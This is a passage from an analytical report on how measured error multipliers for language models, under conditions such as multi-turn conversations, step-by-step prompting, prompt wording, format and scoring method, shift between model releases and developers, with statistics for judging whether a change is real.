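With all three kinds of change, GPT 5.1 lost 16% of its accuracy on maths, 8% on database queries, 31% on search and 100% on programming. GPT 5.5, the newer model, lost 19%, 11%, 12% and 7% respectively. Its losses were larger on maths and database queries but much smaller on search and programming.

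GPT 5.1's total failure on programming is weak evidence that it misunderstood the conversation. Tack and colleagues found that it used up its allowance of 100 tool calls per message, mostly looking through files, and timed out. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 also scored zero. The researchers had raised the allowance to 200 for two other models that often hit the limit, and one, DeepSeek V3.2, lost no accuracy. A different allowance might have given GPT 5.1 a very different multiplier.

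The "details added" column is the closest to the original experiment, and most of its effects are small. When Laban and colleagues split school maths problems across several turns, GPT-4o's error rate rose from 6% to 32%. GPT 5.5's rose from 1% to 4% in the later test, even though it got no credit for right answers before the final message. Newer models may be better at this, but the later test is also easier, adding details in only two further messages. On search, however, added details eliminated GPT 5.5's advantage over GPT 5.1.

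These results also test the practice, common in human reliability analysis, of multiplying the factors for separate conditions together. On maths, GPT 5.5 had a baseline error rate of 1%, and its multipliers for the three kinds of change are 4, 3 and 12.5. Their product is 150, which would mean an error rate of 150%. Multiplying the odds instead gives 64%, but the measured rate was 19.5%. The separate multipliers are very uncertain because the baseline is only two errors in 200. However, the product is also too high for GPT 5.1 on maths (34% predicted, 18% measured) and for both models on database queries.

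### Questions that need a document search

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, applied the original method to systems that search a collection of documents and pass the results to the model. They split 750 questions into pieces, tested ten models with seven search methods, and scored answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Splitting the questions lowered the average score by 11.7%, and by 17% when the models had no documents.

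Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points when instructions were revealed over several turns instead of in a single message. The highest-scoring model, OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, lost 5.4. Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma with a single message but about the same over several turns. However, the gap between Gemma's good and bad runs nearly doubled, which its average score doesn't show.

Most of the loss in this study came from rewording. Averaged over the seven search methods, putting the reworded pieces into a single message lowered scores by about 5.8 points, and sending them one at a time recovered about 0.6. A keyword search is sensitive to the exact words in the question, and several messages give it several chances to find the right passage. Without documents, 2.5 of the 4 points lost came from rewording. With search, the total loss mostly reflects how well the search engine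 handles casual wording, rather than the effect of multiple turns.

Handa and Azad found that answers to the split questions scored 11.6 points lower even in cases where both versions had found every passage needed, so the drop was not due to search alone.

### Programming conversations that keep adding requirements

*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that grow over a conversation. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, wrote 542 Python functions and then changed each one seven times, for instance by adding input checks, a cache and logging. After every change, the researchers reran the benchmark's original tests. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, the code lost behaviour that had worked earlier.

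These percentages aren't condition multipliers, because no version of the test gives the model all eight requests at once. Some of the lost behaviour may come from the requests themselves. If a model adds strict input checks, its code may reject an unusual input that the original tests expect it to accept, and the steepest losses came after requests for error handling and for broader input. The results show that the problem is common across developers, but the models are mostly older than those in the other 2026 studies, so the results don't show whether it is shrinking.

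### Misled by earlier answers, or misreading the user

Laban and colleagues think that a model's earlier answers mislead it. A model that hears about the snowballs but not about the melting may answer "three hours", when the right answer is five. When it learns about the melting, it tends to patch that answer instead of starting again. The researchers found that models often gave a full answer too early, that later answers became bloated, and that longer replies contained more assumptions. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, wrote replies that were 33% longer on average and did no better than the other models.

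Laban and colleagues' best evidence, in the 2026 version of their paper, comes from a follow-up in which the user ends a failed conversation by saying that the earlier answers were wrong and listing all the pieces of the instructions again. GPT-4o solved 91% of the pass-or-fail tasks when it got such a list in a fresh chat. Adding the list at the end of failed conversations raised its overall success rate only from 59% to 77%. The information was the same, so something earlier in the conversation must have caused the additional failures. The translation results support this explanation. Each new message added two sentences to translate, so earlier answers stayed valid, and neither model tested did worse.

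Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue instead that models misread what the user wants. Users leave things out, and a model fills the gaps with what an average user would mean. It may also take a short follow-up as approval of its last answer when the user meant it as a correction. The researchers put a second model between the user and the assistant to rewrite the conversation as one complete instruction, and they report that performance recovered substantially.

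That recovery fits both explanations, because the rewritten instruction also removes the assistant's earlier answers from its input. The theoretical argument is weaker. It assumes that the missing information is absent from the conversation, but in the benchmark the user has revealed every piece by the end. The researchers also cite a constant drop of about 60% across models as a sign of a structural limit. In the original results, models *kept* about 60% of their score, with a range of 50% to 66%.

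Misreading what the user wants does seem to matter when the user changes the question. Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 after each message to state what the user currently wanted. It was right at least 96% of the time when the user added or corrected details, but only 82% of the time when the user had changed the question twice. On database queries where the user changed the question, restating the current request in every message raised GPT 5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%. Its accuracy was 80% when the request came in a single message.

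The two explanations predict different things for the next release. If the model's earlier answers cause the errors, a developer could train it to wait, ask, or discard a bad first attempt, and the multiplier could fall sharply without warning. If the problem is missing knowledge about the user, larger models and better training shouldn't reduce the loss much on their own, and it should stay about the same until systems learn individual users' habits. On gradually revealed tasks, Gemma's small loss and the small effects of added details on GPT 5.5's maths and database scores are evidence against the second prediction. That prediction has held so far for changed questions, at least on maths, where GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5 made almost exactly the same number of errors.

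### Direction, order and size

The direction of the effect has been more consistent across models for instructions revealed over several turns than for prompt format or tool faults. Tack and colleagues tested nine models on four kinds of task, and revealing instructions this way lowered accuracy in 35 of the 36 combinations and left it unchanged in the other. An analyst can reasonably assume that a new model will also do worse when details arrive in pieces, as long as each piece can change the whole answer.

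The order of these effects is less reliable. Changing the question did the most harm on maths and database queries for both GPT models, but on search and programming, added details did the most harm for GPT 5.5. The kinds of task most affected also differ between models. In the original experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 84% of its Python score and 35% of its tool-calling score, while Cohere's Command A kept 62% and 73%.

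The size of the multiplier varied between models. On school maths, the nine models got between 1% and 4.5% wrong with a single message and between 17% and 26.5% wrong with all three kinds of change, which gives multipliers from 5.9 to 19.5. As with the eleven stronger models in the original experiment, the error rate in the long conversation varied less between models than the multiplier did, but only within one test design. On the same kind of maths problem, GPT-4o had a 32% error rate in one study and GPT 5.5 had a 4% error rate in another. No model was tested in both studies, so it is unclear how much of that difference comes from better models.

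## Telling a model to reason step by step

Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers is meant to reduce errors, and it cut the error rates of some 2022 models by half or more. Developers have since trained models to reason without being asked, so the instruction may now have much less effect.

### The original experiment

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues compared two prompts that put a few solved examples, usually eight, in front of each question. The standard prompt gave only the question and answer for each example, while the chain-of-thought prompt also included the steps in between. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three, and the added steps work out that two cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Later in 2022, Kojima and colleagues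 showed that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could have a similar effect without any examples.

The table gives the multipliers for adding reasoning steps. GSM8K contains school maths problems that take several steps, MAWPS is an easier collection, and CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life. PaLM and LaMDA are Google models, and the other two models are from OpenAI.

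| Model | GSM8K errors without steps | GSM8K | MAWPS | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 95.1% | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 90.4% | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 82.1% | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 93.5% | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| text-davinci-002 | 84.4% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 1.29 |
| Codex | 80.3% | 0.46 | 0.35 | 1.25 |

Within the PaLM family, step-by-step reasoning helped larger models more on maths. If it had cut the largest model's GSM8K errors by the same proportion as the 62-billion-parameter model's, the largest model would have got 64% of the problems wrong, but it got 43% wrong. Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made more errors with step-by-step reasoning, because the reasoning they wrote was fluent but illogical. On the everyday questions, it raised both OpenAI models' errors by about a quarter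 and slightly lowered those of Google's models. Wei and colleagues list as a limitation that the gains "did not transfer perfectly among models".

The type of problem mattered at least as much as the model. On the one-step problems in MAWPS, the largest PaLM got 94.1% right with either prompt. On the multi-step problems, step-by-step prompting cut its error rate from 57.8% to 5.3%, a multiplier of 0.09. Wei and colleagues suspect that the method helps most when the task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and larger models given ordinary examples do barely better than smaller ones.

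LaMDA solved 6.5% of the GSM8K problems with the standard prompt and 14.3% when the examples in the prompt included reasoning steps. It solved 6.4% when a row of dots replaced the steps, and 6.1% when the steps came after the answer. So the improvement depends on the model writing out its reasoning before it gives an answer.

The wording of the reasoning steps in the prompt also mattered. One task was to track whether a coin was still heads up after several people had either flipped it or left it alone. LaMDA was right about half the time with the standard prompt, 99.6% of the time with steps written by one researcher, and 71.4% of the time with steps written by another. A multiplier for chain-of-thought prompting is therefore specific to the examples used to measure it.

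### Why the multiplier moves towards 1

By the end of 2024, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to train its o1 models to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, every frontier model now reasons. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared models trained to reason with counterparts that were not, in seven model families. The models trained to reason corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of responses, and the others in 3% to 15%.

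Some simple algebra shows what this does to the multiplier. Let *e₀* be the error rate when a model answers directly and *e₁* the rate when it reasons first. Without the instruction the model reasons on a share *r* of the tasks, and with it on a share *s*. Then

**multiplier = (*s* × *e₁* + (1 − *s*) × *e₀*) / (*r* × *e₁* + (1 − *r*) × *e₀*)**

In this invented example, the model gets 40% of tasks wrong when it answers directly and 10% when it reasons, and it always reasons when told to.

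| Share of tasks on which it reasons unasked | Baseline errors | Errors with the instruction | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 25% | 10% | 0.40 |
| 90% | 13% | 10% | 0.77 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |

The error rate with the instruction is the same for every model, and only the baseline changes. Applying the first model's multiplier of 0.25 to the last model's baseline would give a forecast of 2.5% errors, a quarter of the true rate. When a helpful condition has since become part of the model, reusing its old multiplier counts the benefit twice and makes the forecast too optimistic.

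The algebra assumes that the tasks on which a model reasons unasked are no easier or harder than the rest, which is unlikely to be exactly true. It still helps in interpreting a multiplier of 1, which can occur either because the model reasons whether or not it is told to, or because it ignores the instruction and never reasons. GPT-4 ignored the instruction in Chen and colleagues' prime-number test in June 2023. An analyst can often tell the two cases apart from the length of the replies, or from the number of reasoning tokens if the developer reports it.

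### The instruction on newer models

Results were already mixed in 2023. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) tested chain-of-thought prompting on abstract puzzles. On two of the puzzle sets, the prompting raised GPT-3.5's accuracy but left GPT-4's unchanged or slightly lower. On a multiple-choice set, every model did worse with it.

The most direct test is the second Prompting Science Report, published in 2025 by Wharton's Generative AI Labs. It compares asking models to think step by step with asking them to answer directly, using 198 graduate-level science questions with 25 attempts at each. On models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step request raised average accuracy modestly but made answers more variable, so the models sometimes failed questions they had otherwise got right. Many of these models already wrote out some reasoning by default, and the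 request made little difference to them. On reasoning models, the request improved accuracy little if at all, and replies took about 20% to 80% longer.

The algebra predicts that pattern, but Khan's result doesn't fit it. On a model he identified as GPT-5, a plain request to reason step by step had a multiplier of 0.61. If the model really was GPT-5 and was reasoning by default, the instruction still helped considerably. But the version he names has an early date, so he may have been testing an older model that usually answered directly.

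Developers' guides disagree about the instruction. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models says there is no need to tell them to think step by step, because they reason internally. The developers of two open lines of reasoning models, the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models and QwQ, recommended the opposite. According to *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), their suggested prompt for maths begins "Please reason step by step" and then asks the model to put the final answer in a box. Both recommendations are developers' statements about their own products, not measurements. The second recommendation may have less to do with reasoning than it seems, since the same sentence also sets the answer format, which makes the answers easier for a program to grade.

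### Switching the reasoning off

Reasoning still matters even if the instruction to reason no longer does. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3, all of which have a setting that turns thinking off or nearly off. Another model judged whether each reply at that setting contained visible reasoning before the answer. It found such reasoning in 5% of replies to yes-or-no questions, 46% of replies to multiple-choice questions and 99.7% of replies to open-ended maths problems.

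The models still reasoned on the maths questions when the setting was labelled "off", so telling them to think step by step could hardly have made them reason more often. The instruction could make more difference on the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, where adding it brought back visible reasoning in many of the models. GPT-5.4 was the main exception and mostly kept giving only the answer. In the formula, *r* depends on the type of question and *s* on the model.

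The answer format can change whether a model reasons visibly on the same problem. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers in two other formats and tested Qwen3-32B on all three. The model reasoned visibly on 87% of the original questions, on 37% when the question proposed an answer and asked whether it was right, and on 90% when the model had to produce the number itself.

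The researchers then tried to stop the reasoning altogether. On the open-ended problems, telling the models to answer "directly without any reasoning" cut accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average. With four models, they used the stricter method of starting the reply themselves, so that the model had to continue from "The answer is", and scored only the first answer it gave.

| Type of question | Errors, thinking off | Errors, reply starts with the answer | Multiplier |
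|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 16.2% | 25.3% | 1.6 |
| Multiple choice | 22.3% | 40.1% | 1.8 |
| Open-ended maths | 16.2% | 67.2% | 4.1 |

Some of these errors are empty or broken answers, which were counted as wrong and came nearly all from DeepSeek. They make up 6.9% of the yes-or-no replies, so they could account for most of the nine-point rise in errors on those questions. They make up 5.7% of the replies to the maths problems, so they could account for little of the 51-point rise there. The comparison is slightly uneven because the forced version used a different DeepSeek release and smaller samples for two of the Qwen models.

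The benefit of reasoning therefore now comes from the model's defaults and settings rather than from the prompt. OpenAI's reasoning models accept an effort level from none to max, and lower levels are faster and cheaper. A company that picks a low level to save money, or forces every reply into a single label so that its software can read it, may bring back errors that reasoning had removed. For a current model, reasoning effort is probably a more useful condition to test than a step-by-step instruction, and a baseline error rate is hard to interpret unless the effort level is recorded with it.

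But reasoning doesn't help on every task. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, asked models to rate how a robot should behave in social situations and compared the ratings with those of human participants. Chain-of-thought prompting made the match worse, possibly because people answer such questions by intuition. It also worsened results for OpenAI's two older models on CommonsenseQA, and for every model tested on the multiple-choice abstract puzzles. Today's models reason whether or not anyone asks, so if the same holds for them, their baseline error rates would already include the harm. No one seems to have tested this by giving old and new models the same questions.

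### Worked examples, politeness, threats and roles

The effect of worked examples without reasoning steps varied even among closely related models. In the toxicity tests on five GPT-3.5 models, the multiplier for adding two such examples ranged from 0.49 to 1.15. For reasoning models, the evidence is mainly statements from developers. DeepSeek wrote in its 2025 paper on R1 that examples in the prompt consistently made the model perform worse, and it recommended describing the problem directly. OpenAI advises users of its reasoning models to try a prompt without examples first. Neither statement includes the figures needed to calculate a multiplier. The statements justify retesting examples written for an older model, but not deleting them untested.

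Politeness has been studied more closely. Yin and colleagues (2024) reported that rude prompts often lowered the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation models, but extra politeness didn't reliably help. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the 198 science questions used in the second report, with 100 attempts at each. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

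Across all 198 questions, the two wordings did about equally well on GPT-4o. On GPT-4o mini, the polite wording did better by 6.6 percentage points on one of three pass marks (a correct answer in most of the 100 attempts). On one question, GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 points between the wordings, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. Some gaps will arise by chance among that many questions, but not gaps that large with 100 attempts each. An average multiplier close to 1 can therefore hide large effects that cancel out, which makes it a poor guide for a company whose product sends the model nearly the same question all day.

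The size of a multiplier depends on what counts as a failure. In the same experiment, Meincke and colleagues also removed the sentence telling the model how to format its answer. When GPT-4o had to be right in all 100 attempts to pass a question, removing the sentence multiplied its failures by about 1.12. When it only had to be right in most of them, the multiplier was about 1.02, which is well within chance. The format instruction made the model more consistent but didn't help it solve more questions.

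The lab's third report found that threatening a model or offering it a tip generally had no significant effect on benchmark accuracy, though again accuracy rose on some individual questions and fell on others. The lab also tested telling the model to act as an expert on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* reports no consistent gain across six models, and worse results in some cases. Penn Today, the university's news site, notes that guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic encourages users to assign such roles. A role may still improve tone or style, which these tests didn't score, but the tests give an analyst no reason to forecast a lower error rate when the prompt assigns a role.

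## What the cases share, and why measured effects differ between models

The table compares the effects of seven operating conditions, first between releases from one developer and then between models from different developers. Effect sizes are error multipliers unless a cell gives percentage points or an accuracy ratio.

| Condition | Compared between | Direction | Order | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
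| Prompt wording | Releases | Often changed | Better of two prompts changed in 6 of 17 updates | Instruction last: 2.10, 1.35, 1.10, 0.78, 1.54 |
| Prompt wording | Developers | Differed | Better prompt differed | 0.68 to 1.08 on the newest versions |
| Prompt format | Releases | Reversed for JSON | Reversed | 0.81, then 1.39 |
| Prompt format | Developers | Differed | Best format differed | Worst format 1.1 to 1.7 times the best |
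| Input length | Releases | Held in all nine | No data | 4.8, 2.1, 1.2 for three GLM releases |
| Input length | Developers | Held in 25 of 26 models | No data | 1.2 to 2.3 for the middle half |
| Question in the middle | Releases | Held among unanswered problems, not among worked examples | Unanswered problems always did more harm | One drop fell from 94 to 54 points, three changed by 4 or less |
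| Question in the middle | Developers | As above | As above | Drops of 18 to 94 points |
| Tool disturbances | Releases | New interface still hurt, rewording stopped hurting | Changed | New interface: 1.16, then 1.31 |
| Tool disturbances | Developers | Rewording hurt all 15 models | Rewording worst and faults mildest, by median | Accuracy ratio of 0.76 to 0.96 for rewording |
| Several turns | Releases | Mostly held | Held on maths, changed on programming | 9, then 19.5 on maths |
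| Several turns | Developers | Held in 35 of 36 tests | Depended on model and task | 5.9 to 19.5 on maths |
| Step-by-step instruction | Releases | Helped, then stopped helping | No data | 0.40, then 1.00 |
| Step-by-step instruction | Developers | Held on maths for large models, differed on everyday questions | No data | 0.92 and 1.29 on everyday questions |

The direction of the effect was most consistent across models for long inputs and for instructions spread over several turns. Both obviously make the task harder, because the model must search more text or revise an early answer. The direction was least consistent for changes in wording and format, where neither version of the prompt is obviously harder.

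Multipliers stayed about the same size in only a few pairs of models. Examples are the two Llama 70B releases on long inputs (1.9 and 1.8), GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 over several turns (5.8 and 6.2), and two Claude Opus models with all their tools loaded at once (1.96 and 1.72). Belonging to the same family is weak evidence that models have similar multipliers. For example, the length multipliers of the three GLM releases span a wider range than those of the middle half of 26 models from many developers.

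The table probably overstates the instability somewhat, because a study in which a popular prompt stops working is easier to publish than one that finds no change, and because some of the entries are the most extreme results from a larger set.

### Training against a known weakness

Developers can train a model on the conditions that cause it trouble. Two experiments from 2026 tested how far this works for prompts.

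In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Each version had three wordings, and a model passed a question in a given format if it answered at least two of the three correctly. The researchers measured robustness as the number of questions a model passed in all four formats, divided by the number it passed in at least one.

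They then gave GLM4-9B, an open model, extra training on separate questions in one of several ways. A control model trained only on multiple-choice questions, with as many examples as the model that saw 30% of the questions in all four formats. The last column below is the fill-in-the-blank error rate divided by the multiple-choice error rate.

| Extra training | Passed in at least one format | Passed in all four | Robustness | Fill-in-the-blank multiplier |
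|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 0.158 | 1.44 |
| All questions in four formats | 92.2% | 19.6% | 0.213 | 1.42 |
| 30% of questions in four formats | 90.2% | 17.8% | 0.197 | 1.46 |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 0.148 | 1.65 |

Training on four formats raised robustness by 35%, while extra multiple-choice training lowered it slightly. With Llama 3.1 8B, robustness also rose with all four formats, from 0.100 to 0.149, and fell to 0.091 with multiple choice only.

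Training on four formats cut errors by about a tenth on both multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions, so the condition multiplier stayed at about 1.4. Training on multiple choice alone cut multiple-choice errors but slightly raised fill-in-the-blank errors, so the multiplier rose to 1.65. A developer that trains for multiple-choice benchmarks could therefore increase a format multiplier without intending to.

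The robustness measure also has a weakness, since a model can guess the right answer to a true-or-false question. On an outside test, BIG-Bench Hard, training on four formats raised accuracy on open questions by only 1.2 points.

The other experiment comes from *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Frederic Sadrieh. He trained two Llama and two Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others that covered different kinds of task. Each dataset had several human-written prompt templates.

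Training adjusts a model's parameters a little at a time, and different wordings of the same example can pull a parameter in different directions. On the smallest Llama, at least two wordings pulled in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters, and averaging across wordings cancelled about a fifth of the adjustment. Sadrieh's methods find the dominant direction for each parameter and average only the adjustments in that direction.

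On the two small models, the score on a single question varied between prompts roughly half as much with this method as with the other training methods. On the two 8-billion-parameter models the advantage disappeared, possibly because Sadrieh trained only a small add-on to each of them. The gap between the best and worst prompt over a whole dataset hardly narrowed on any model. A more consistent model can also be consistently wrong, as on one of the six difficult questions Sadrieh looked at closely, where the retrained model gave the same wrong answer with every prompt.

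He also found that the best prompt depends heavily on the question. On average, 54% of the gap between the best and worst prompts on individual questions did not come from one prompt being better overall. A multiplier measured on one set of questions may therefore not hold on another, even for the same model.

Both experiments show that training can make a prompt's effect larger or smaller, but neither removed it. Developers vary prompts in training. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, point out that public training sets such as FLAN already mix many prompt templates. But outsiders seldom know which weaknesses a developer worked on before a release.

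The newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested mostly no longer lost accuracy when a problem was surrounded by worked examples, but they still did when it was surrounded by unanswered problems. Targeted training that covered worked examples better would explain this, but so would several other differences between the old and new models.

### Whether stronger models are less sensitive

Some evidence suggests that sensitivity shrinks as models improve. If it always did, an analyst could use an old multiplier as a safe upper limit for a new model. In the multi-format experiment, GLM4-32B had a robustness of 0.289 without extra training, above the 0.213 that the 9-billion-parameter version reached after training. Among models that process images as well as text, *Promptception* (2025) found that those with about 1 billion parameters were more sensitive to prompts than those with 7 to 38 billion.

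*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* makes the widest comparison, covering 50 open models. Besides size and instruction training, it associates lower sensitivity with worked examples in the prompt and with dense architectures, which use the whole network for every word. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, were generally more sensitive.

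However, that study didn't measure error rates. The researchers split a model's confidence in the right answer into contributions from combinations of words, such as "green" and "hand", which together can mean a beginner. They then measured how much these contributions changed after a trivial edit to the prompt, such as putting "Answers" in capitals. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important contributions were unstable. A model can therefore look sensitive by this measure without making more errors.

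Evidence from the models' answers is mixed on whether larger models are less sensitive to prompt wording. In Sadrieh's thesis, the gap between the best and worst prompt shrank from the small Llama to the large one but grew from the small Qwen to the large one. In Cao and colleagues' results for Llama 2, which he cites, the spread across prompts grew slightly with model size even though average performance rose. The 70B model scored 9.4% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best, so its error rate was about twice as high with the worst prompt. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites one study in which larger models were more robust and another in which even strong models did much worse with the least favourable wording.

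Models that follow instructions strictly may be more sensitive to wording, as *Promptception* reports for some of the models it tested. The prompts at Tursio that broke on GPT-4.1 fit this pattern.

Another problem is that spread in percentage points has to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) found, over 132,000 prompt variations, that prompts with higher average performance were also more stable, and this ceiling could explain part of that result. We can check this with data from Hua and colleagues, who ran 12 prompt templates on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and had another model judge the answers. The table shows the standard deviation across the templates, in percentage points and relative to the error rate.

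| Model | Average errors | Spread in points | Spread divided by errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.2% | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Ministral 8B | 16.5% | 1.05 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 14.1% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.7% | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.3% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.1% | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.8% | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Measured in percentage points, the stronger models look as steady as the weaker ones or steadier. Relative to their error rates, though, the three strongest are about twice as sensitive as the four weakest. All these effects are small, and a typical change of template would raise GPT-4.1 mini's errors by only about a tenth. Still, a multiplier measured on an older model isn't a safe upper limit for a stronger one.

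### Very low baseline error rates

Low baselines can make a multiplier jump in two ways, even if the model's reaction to the condition hasn't changed.

The first reason is arithmetic, as in the insurer example. If a condition causes errors on an extra 2% of tasks regardless of the baseline error rate, it multiplies the error rate by 1.5 when the baseline is 4% and by 11 when the baseline is 0.2%. Something like this probably explains most of the variation in the multipliers for instructions revealed over several turns.

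The second reason is noise in small error counts. If a tester measures a multiplier of 3 from 4 baseline errors, uncertainty about the baseline alone makes any true value from about 1.1 to 8 plausible. With 16 baseline errors the range is 1.8 to 4.9, and with 100 it is 2.5 to 3.6. Many of the multipliers for questions in the middle of long inputs are based on only one or two baseline errors.

Low baselines explain much of the variation in the size of the effect between models. They can't explain why a condition would raise errors in one model and lower them in another, unless the noise is large enough to hide the effect's true direction.

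### Several changes in one release

A new release often differs from the old one in size, default reasoning, architecture and serving software at once. The data are seldom enough to separate the effects of these changes, but two cases come close.

Ma and colleagues list the training method and interface (text completion or chat) of each of the five GPT-3.5 models in their toxicity tests. Only the update from March to June 2023 changed neither, yet with that update, putting the instruction last went from slightly harmful to helpful. Changes in training method and interface therefore can't fully explain why the effect differs between models.

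Zhang and colleagues see no sign that the accuracy lost to unanswered problems in the input depends on the reasoning setting, although four models are too few to rule that out. GLM-5.1 was the only one of their newer models that didn't reason by default, so it should have done clearly worse than the other three if reasoning protected a model. At 64,000 tokens it lost more accuracy than two of them but slightly less than MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Zhang and colleagues also used a different provider for each developer's models, and they consider the direction of their results more reliable than comparisons of effect size between providers.

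### Errors that come from the scoring

Part of a measured prompt effect may come from how testers score answers. In a common method for multiple-choice tests, the model doesn't write an answer. The scoring program picks the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Other programs search the model's written answer for an exact phrase. Both methods can mark a model wrong when it would answer correctly in its own words.

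Hua and colleagues tested 12 templates with seven models on six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under option scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged its written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point.

Rankings of the four open models also became more consistent. The average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on a set of graduate-level science questions, where the rankings still varied a good deal with the template. On maths problems, a carefully written scoring program that recognises equivalent expressions did as well as the judge.

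Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. That seems right for some older results, especially those based on option scoring, but it is too strong for individual questions. In their check with human graders, all 12 templates led to the same verdict on only 73% of questions, and 52% of the graduate-level ones.

Sadrieh argues nearly the opposite, that option scoring can hide sensitivity to the prompt. A model is marked correct as long as the right option stays slightly ahead of the others, even if another prompt would lead it to write something quite different. In his tests, the gap between the best and worst prompts was smaller with option scoring than with Rouge-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with the reference answer. But Rouge-L penalises correct answers that are worded differently, the flaw Hua and colleagues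 criticise, so it may exaggerate sensitivity. No single correction converts one kind of score into the other.

Judges are sensitive to prompts too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) evaluated four models with five wordings of the judge's instructions. On one question-answering test, models changed rank in 43.3% of the comparisons between wordings, and Qwen3.6-Plus ranked anywhere from first to last. The judge's agreement with people hardly changed overall. Hua and colleagues checked their result with a second judge model but not with reworded instructions. Changing the judge made a difference in one case, where Gemini 2.0 Flash's spread across prompts was 0.5 points with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 2.0 points when Gemini judged itself.

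An analyst can test for a scoring effect with little extra work by saving the models' answers and scoring them again by a different method. If the multiplier changes a lot, the scoring is part of the cause, as it was when GPT-4 began wrapping its code in formatting marks. The rigid score may still be the right one. If a company's software rejects any reply that isn't exactly "approve" or "refuse", a correct answer worded differently is a real failure for that company.

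### Chance, and a test for a real change

Small tests produce measured differences between models even when there are no real ones. With 50 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of 14 points. The margin grows to about 20 points for the difference between two such accuracies, and to about 28 when comparing that difference between two models. Zhang and colleagues measured 27 accuracy differences with worked examples as filler, and only six passed their strict significance test, which adjusted for the number of comparisons.

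Prompt rankings can also change with the sample of questions. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, wrote 20 prompts and ranked them on three open models, using five random draws of questions from each of two benchmarks. With 50 questions per draw, the average rank correlation between two draws ranged from 0.28 to 0.76, depending on the model and benchmark. With 200 questions, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.91. At either size, two draws agreed on the best prompt at most 30% of the time, and in one case five draws of 200 questions produced five different best prompts. Clearly bad prompts stayed near the bottom, so the changes were mostly among prompts of similar quality.

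If two models' prompt rankings have a correlation of 0.5 on 50 questions, that may be no lower than the correlation between either model's own rankings on those questions and on another 50. Researchers who report that the best prompts don't transfer between models should therefore also report how well each model's ranking repeats on new questions.

Running the same questions again can also give different results. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), repeat runs are needed even with the temperature set to zero, because small numerical differences in the computation and unannounced model updates can change the results.

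To decide whether a multiplier has really changed between two models, an analyst can compare the logarithms of the two multipliers. Suppose both models do the same *n* tasks. Model 1 makes *a₁* errors under the reference condition and *b₁* under the condition being tested, so its multiplier is *b₁* / *a₁*. Model 2 makes *a₂* and *b₂*. Then

**z = [ln(b₁ / a₁) − ln(b₂ / a₂)] / s**

**s² = 1/a₁ + 1/b₁ + 1/a₂ + 1/b₂ − 4/n**

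If only chance is at work, *z* is beyond 2 in either direction about one time in 20.

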